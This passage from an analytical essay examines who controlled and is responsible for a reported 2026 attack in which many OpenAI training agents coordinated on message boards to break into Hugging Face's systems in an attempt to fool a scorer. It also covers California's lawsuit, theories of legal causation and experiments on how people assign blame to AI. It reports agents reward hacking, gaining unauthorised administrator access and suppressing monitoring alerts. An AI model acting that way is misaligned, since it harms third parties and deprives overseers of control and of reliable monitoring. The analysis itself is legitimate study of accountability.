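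Removing the coordinators and seeing whether the group compensated would provide better evidence. Something like this happened on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. But hundreds of ordinary members disappeared at about the same time, and the attack had not produced the information the agents wanted, so the drop doesn't show that the coordinators had been in control. METR couldn't rerun the episode without the coordinators because it couldn't query the main model involved. It also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so all these shares are approximate.

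The group comes closer to controlling the outcome than any member does. It steered toward a goal by dropping approaches that failed and moving hundreds of agents to whatever looked most promising, and it had enough varied abilities to get into Hugging Face's systems. It was less successful at its real aim, because METR found no sign that it ever discovered a general way to fool the scorer. A group can therefore control an outcome that none of its members controls. But this group had no membership list and did not last, and nobody can sue it or order it to behave differently.

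Jiang and Naumov's theorem is little help in finding an individual agent to hold responsible. It assumes that each agent acts once and in turn, but these agents acted many times and often simultaneously. Even if the theorem applied, there might be no responsible agent below the seven-hundredth order. It is more useful to look at who set up the situation. OpenAI chose to run the agents in parallel, gave them a shared service for installing software, and could have ended their runs. If it had known about the message board in time, it could have prevented the attack regardless of what the agents wanted.

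Yao's categories matter less here than usual because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. Whether we say that the agents chose a forbidden method of completing their tasks or that they drifted from solving the tasks to deceiving the scorer, OpenAI is responsible.

### What OpenAI should have foreseen

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public at large. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it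 out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The complaint alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026). The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI controlled the agents to make this claim. In a sense it has to show the opposite, that OpenAI released something powerful into a setting where the company had too little control, like the driver in *Dalloway* who let go of the reins.

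Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack this company to study a scorer, but it was much easier to predict that agents trained to exploit software might exploit the software around them. Yao reports a view among legal scholars that courts should ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao finds this approach more useful for showing that a company had a duty of care than for dividing fault among several parties. That limitation matters less in this suit because Bonta is seeking changes to one company's conduct, not a division of the loss.

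When OpenAI learned what its agents were doing could be decisive. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and a model had gained administrator access to the shared software service on 26 June. If OpenAI's staff noticed these events at the time, it will be hard to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable. If they found them only later, in old logs, the state will have to show that they should have been looking. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. That supports an order to improve monitoring now, but it is not evidence of what anyone could have foreseen in July.

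## Whether legal causation tracks facts, common sense or policy

If California's suit against OpenAI goes to trial, a judge may have to rule on whether the company's conduct legally caused the break-in at Hugging Face. That ruling would help show who controlled the attack only if judges base findings of legal causation on how the harm came about. They might instead rely on common sense, or decide who should pay and describe that decision in causal language. Legal scholars have defended all three views.

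### Policy under another name

In the 1920s a group of American lawyers known as the legal realists argued that judges' stated reasons were often not their real ones. According to Moore's *Causation and Responsibility* (1999), one of them, Henry Edgerton, treated "proximate cause" as a label for the result of weighing social and individual interests case by case. Some old rules fit this description well because they set limits that nobody could discover from the physical facts. A New York decision of 1866 made a railway liable for the first house its sparks ignited, but not for other houses the fire then reached. Another rule presumed that an attack had not caused a death if the victim died more than a year and a day later.

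Jane Stapleton and Richard Wright, who devised the NESS test, defend a narrower version of this view. They accept that factual cause is a question of fact, but argue that legal cause depends on policy, such as the purpose of the rule the defendant broke. Summers (2018) reports in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that Stapleton calls judges' appeals to common sense "vacuous camouflage".

The best argument that legal causation depends on more than the facts is that the answer can change with the branch of law. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, imagines an attacker who leaves a man unconscious and badly hurt in a dangerous part of a city. A member of a rival gang finds the man and shoots him dead, which the attacker had foreseen might happen. In criminal law, the first attacker did not kill him, because the gunman's free choice intervened. A civil court would typically hold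 the first attacker liable for the death. The events are the same in both courts, so something other than the facts must explain the difference.

Gardner's *Causation in the Law* replies that the contrast between policy and causation is false, because one important legal policy is to make responsibility depend on what people causally contributed. Policy might settle how large a contribution has to be, while the size of the contribution remains a fact, just as a legislature chooses a speed limit but not how fast a car is going. This is convincing when courts disagree about a threshold. It is less helpful in the gang case, where the two courts disagree about whether someone else's choice should protect the attacker, and may agree about how much he contributed.

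### Defining responsibility in a circle

If legal cause is policy, anyone who uses it to define AI control risks reasoning in a circle:

1. A company is responsible for a harm if its AI controlled the harm.
2. The AI controlled the harm if what it did was a legal cause of the harm.
3. What it did was a legal cause if the company ought to be responsible.

Simester quotes the legal scholar D. M. Clarke, who worries that if causation depended on liability, it would be a "mere tautology" to say that people are liable for an injury because they caused it.

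A causal test can contain a norm without being circular, however. Suppose an AI adviser's control over a loan depends partly on whether the bank allows its officers to reject recommendations. One can check this in the bank's rules without deciding who is to blame for any refusal. The test would be circular only if one had to decide who was responsible for the refusal before deciding who controlled it. A definition of control can therefore use the facts that judges relied on, such as how often banks followed SCHUFA's scores, without including the judges' conclusion.

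### What the man in the street would say

Judges often say they are applying common sense. In 1942 Lord Wright said that the law should understand causation as "the man in the street" would. Hart and Honoré took such remarks seriously and looked for the principles behind how people ordinarily talk about causes. They argued that people give free choices a special place and also pick out whatever was abnormal. For example, people say that a dropped cigarette caused a fire, not the oxygen in the air, but they would name the oxygen if the fire was in a laboratory that normally kept it out.

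Critics objected that Hart and Honoré had relied on their own sense of how people talk. Summers answers with experiments by psychologists. In one, based on an example from Hart and Honoré's book, a small fire spread because either a person or the wind fanned the flames. Participants saw the person as a more important cause than the wind, as Hart and Honoré had predicted.

In another experiment, a university receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants are allowed to take and professors are not, although both usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor had caused the problem, and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. Each had taken one pen, as people in their position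 usually did, so the participants were evidently responding to the broken rule. Many later studies found the same effect.

Stapleton objected that Hart and Honoré's idea of abnormality couldn't explain why courts treat a breach of duty as a cause even when such breaches are common. In the pen experiment, ordinary people do this too, which answers her objection. Summers concludes that lawyers have been wrong to treat common sense and normative judgment as alternatives. The argument is a strong defence of the view that common sense has definite content.

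But the same experiment raises the problem of circularity again. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues think that people call the professor the cause because they already blame him. Others think the broken rule makes it easier to imagine him leaving the pen alone. Summers thinks it is too early to choose between these explanations. If Alicke is right, jurors who are asked what caused a harm answer partly according to whom they blame. Summers warns that a witness's likeability or past convictions could sway judges too, without their noticing. Summers doesn't claim that judges should follow common sense, and leaves the question of whether they do to later research.

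Common sense may be a particularly poor guide to AI. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people predict one another's behaviour from shared biology and experience, and make mistakes when they predict AI systems the same way. If a court asked only what an ordinary person would have foreseen, a developer could escape liability because its product behaved strangely. Rane would instead ask what each party knew about the system and whether that party acted responsibly on that knowledge. This puts more of the burden on developers, because they can test the system.

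### A relation that comes in degrees

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, holds that causation is a real relation, whatever the law says about it. On his account, it comes in degrees and fades along a chain of events. Simester accepts this for direct physical causation, and gives the example of someone who drops a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later divides in two. The person can choose which side of the stream the ball starts on, but the water pushes it about so much that they may have no control over which channel it enters.

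Two stabbing cases suggest that courts respond to physical facts. In *R v Smith*, the victim's helpers dropped him twice on the way to a medical station, where an officer gave him the wrong treatment. He was still bleeding from the bayonet wound when he died, and the court upheld Smith's murder conviction. In *R v Jordan*, the wound had mostly healed by the time hospital staff gave the victim too much fluid and a drug he was known not to tolerate. The appeal court quashed Jordan's conviction. The state of the wounds explains the difference better than blame does, since Jordan was not obviously less blameworthy than Smith.

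Simester also cites the death of the actor Brandon Lee, whom a fellow actor shot during filming with a wrongly prepared prop gun. The shooter was not at fault. If causation required fault, as the judges held in *R v Hughes*, he would not have caused the death, and Simester finds that plainly false.

A New Zealand case from 1986 poses a problem for Moore. A man assaulted a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, where the incoming tide drowned her. The Court of Appeal held that he had caused her death. But no continuous physical chain runs from the punch to the drowning, because he didn't bring about the tide. As Simester presents Moore's theory, the attacker only created an opportunity for the tide to drown her, and somebody who ties a person to a railway track only creates an opportunity for a train to hit them. Both conclusions are hard to believe. Simester's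 own solution is to recognise a second, indirect kind of causation, in which whether one chain of events counts as leading to another depends partly on norms.

Courts also make little use of degrees of causation, and normally ask only whether a contribution was large enough to count. Moore notes that in 1975 the California Supreme Court wrote that the parties to an accident should share damages in proportion to their causal responsibility, but changed this to their degree of fault before final publication. Judges would in any case struggle to measure a causal share. Gardner describes one proposal, based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, under which a factor contributes more if smaller changes to it would have made bigger differences to the result. In the loan example, changing one word of the AI's advice moves the chance of refusal from 0.90 to 0.05. An applicant might need thousands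 of dollars of extra income for the same reduction, and it is unclear how anyone could tell which change is smaller.

Moore's theory would keep a definition of AI control from being circular, because it settles the causal facts before anyone considers responsibility. But the facts that matter needn't form a physical chain. The attacker on the beach could have left the woman above the high-water mark, where the tide would not have reached her. One can establish that fact about his options without deciding how much he deserves to be punished.

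### Who caused the bank hack

If legal causation even partly follows ordinary judgment, it matters how people judge harms that involve AI. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five studies of these judgments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants in the UK and the US read a story about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. They also answered similar questions about blame and foreseeability, and judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

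The 50 participants in Study 1 considered a case in which a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. They rated the AI 80.4 for causality and the user 42.2. For blame, they rated the AI 78.4 and the user 45.

Study 2 compared three versions of the story, each with a little over 50 participants.

| Version | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 |
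| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI sets its own goal and chooses to hack | 48.1 | 78.2 |

The ratings reversed when the user specified both the goal and the means. But giving the AI its own goal made no significant difference once it was choosing the means. In the version in the last row, the user asked for nothing. He only told the AI about his political ambitions and his plans to raise money, and the AI began seeking power. Participants still gave him nearly half the maximum score, although he could not have ensured the hack and did not know it would happen, so these ratings are not measuring control.

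In Study 3, with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a man carried out the hack. Combining the two studies shows how people rated a human and an AI in the same role.

| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asks only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chooses to hack when asked for money | 92.7 | 79.5 |

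The human scored significantly higher in every row. The stories did not mirror each other exactly, since participants may have found it odd that the AI wanted money for its own political campaign.

Study 4 added the AI's developer. When the user ordered the hack and the developer had released the AI despite knowing that it could plan attacks on banks, the user scored 85.7, the developer 77.9 and the AI 54.3. When the AI chose to hack and the developer had skipped adequate security tests, the developer scored 81.8, the AI 73.3 and the user 38.1. In this second scenario, the difference between the developer and the AI was not significant, even though the developer was much further from the harm.

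Carro and Lagnado conclude that introducing a developer takes responsibility away from the user but not from the AI, because the user had scored 50.9 in Study 2. But in Study 2 the user wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail missing from Study 4. It was missing from Study 1 as well, and there the user scored 42.2, so the developer may have made little difference. (The user in Study 4 also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which could have raised his score and hidden a larger effect.)

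Study 5 described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, the tool scored 78.4, the language model 68.7 and the user 25.0. The user's score was well below his score in either of the earlier studies, although he had made the same request. When the user ordered the hack, he scored 88.7, and the two components' scores did not differ significantly.

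### People who can sway others

An AI adviser usually affects harm by influencing a person, so judgments about influential people are relevant too. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu ran three experiments in 2026 with 50 participants each. In the first, five club members voted on a proposal, and some could see another member's vote before casting their own. Participants rated each majority member's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. Members who knew that others could see their vote averaged 8.34, those who didn't know averaged 7.90, and those who voted independently averaged 7.57.

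The third experiment is closer to the loan adviser, because some members were mentors who advised others before a private vote. Mentors averaged 8.29 for responsibility, independent voters 7.32 and the mentees who received advice 7.14. Mentors scored 8.47 when all their mentees voted the same way as they did and 7.86 when none did. Participants therefore held mentors more responsible when their influence succeeded, but even mentors whose mentees all voted differently scored above the average independent voter.

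The second experiment replaced the voters with gears in a toy. Gears that could turn others averaged 8.43, compared with 7.15 for the gears they could turn and 6.73 for gears that worked independently. People don't blame gears, so this is evidence that judgments of responsibility can follow causal structure without blame. It doesn't refute Alicke, whose theory concerns harmful human behaviour. When Hu and colleagues allowed for differences between participants in a follow-up analysis, the gap between influential and independent causes held up in all three experiments, but the gap between influenced and independent causes did not.

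These results support holding an adviser responsible even when somebody else makes the decision, but they don't show that the adviser controls the decision. Mentees could always ignore the advice, and about 30 percent did.

### Evidence about control or a bias to correct

Two agents with the same options in the same circumstances have the same power over an outcome. So if people judge a human and an AI differently for doing the same thing, either they assume the options were different or they are responding to something other than control.

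Carro and Lagnado favour the first explanation. People may think that an AI has to follow orders, while a man could refuse them. This would account for most of the role-swap results. A person who gives orders to an obedient machine has more power than a machine that gives orders to a person, and a man who obeys has passed up a chance to stop the crime. If a particular system does have to follow orders, the difference in ratings is evidence about control. But current AI systems sometimes refuse requests, so a court would have to check. The assumption also doesn't explain why a man who chose to hack scored 92.7 and an AI that made the same choice scored 79.5.

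The participants' other answers give this explanation little support. Their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the human did not differ significantly from their estimates for the AI in any of the four roles. They apparently thought the human and the AI had made about the same difference, yet rated the human as more of a cause. Small differences could have gone undetected, and nobody asked the participants directly how much control each party had.

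To separate the explanations, a further experiment could give participants the facts they now have to guess: that the man and the AI each refuse one in ten orders of this kind, and that they would have succeeded equally often. If the ratings then converged, the original gap was about control. If the man still scored higher, the gap would count as a bias for the purpose of defining control, even if there were good reasons to hold a person liable.

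The result of Study 5 looks like a bias. Describing the AI as a planner and a tool doesn't reduce the user's power over what it does, so his lower rating can't be evidence that he had less control. A defence lawyer could exploit this by spending a day explaining the software's components to the jury. The judge could reduce the effect by asking jurors to consider separately what the user asked for, what he knew and whether he could have stopped the system.
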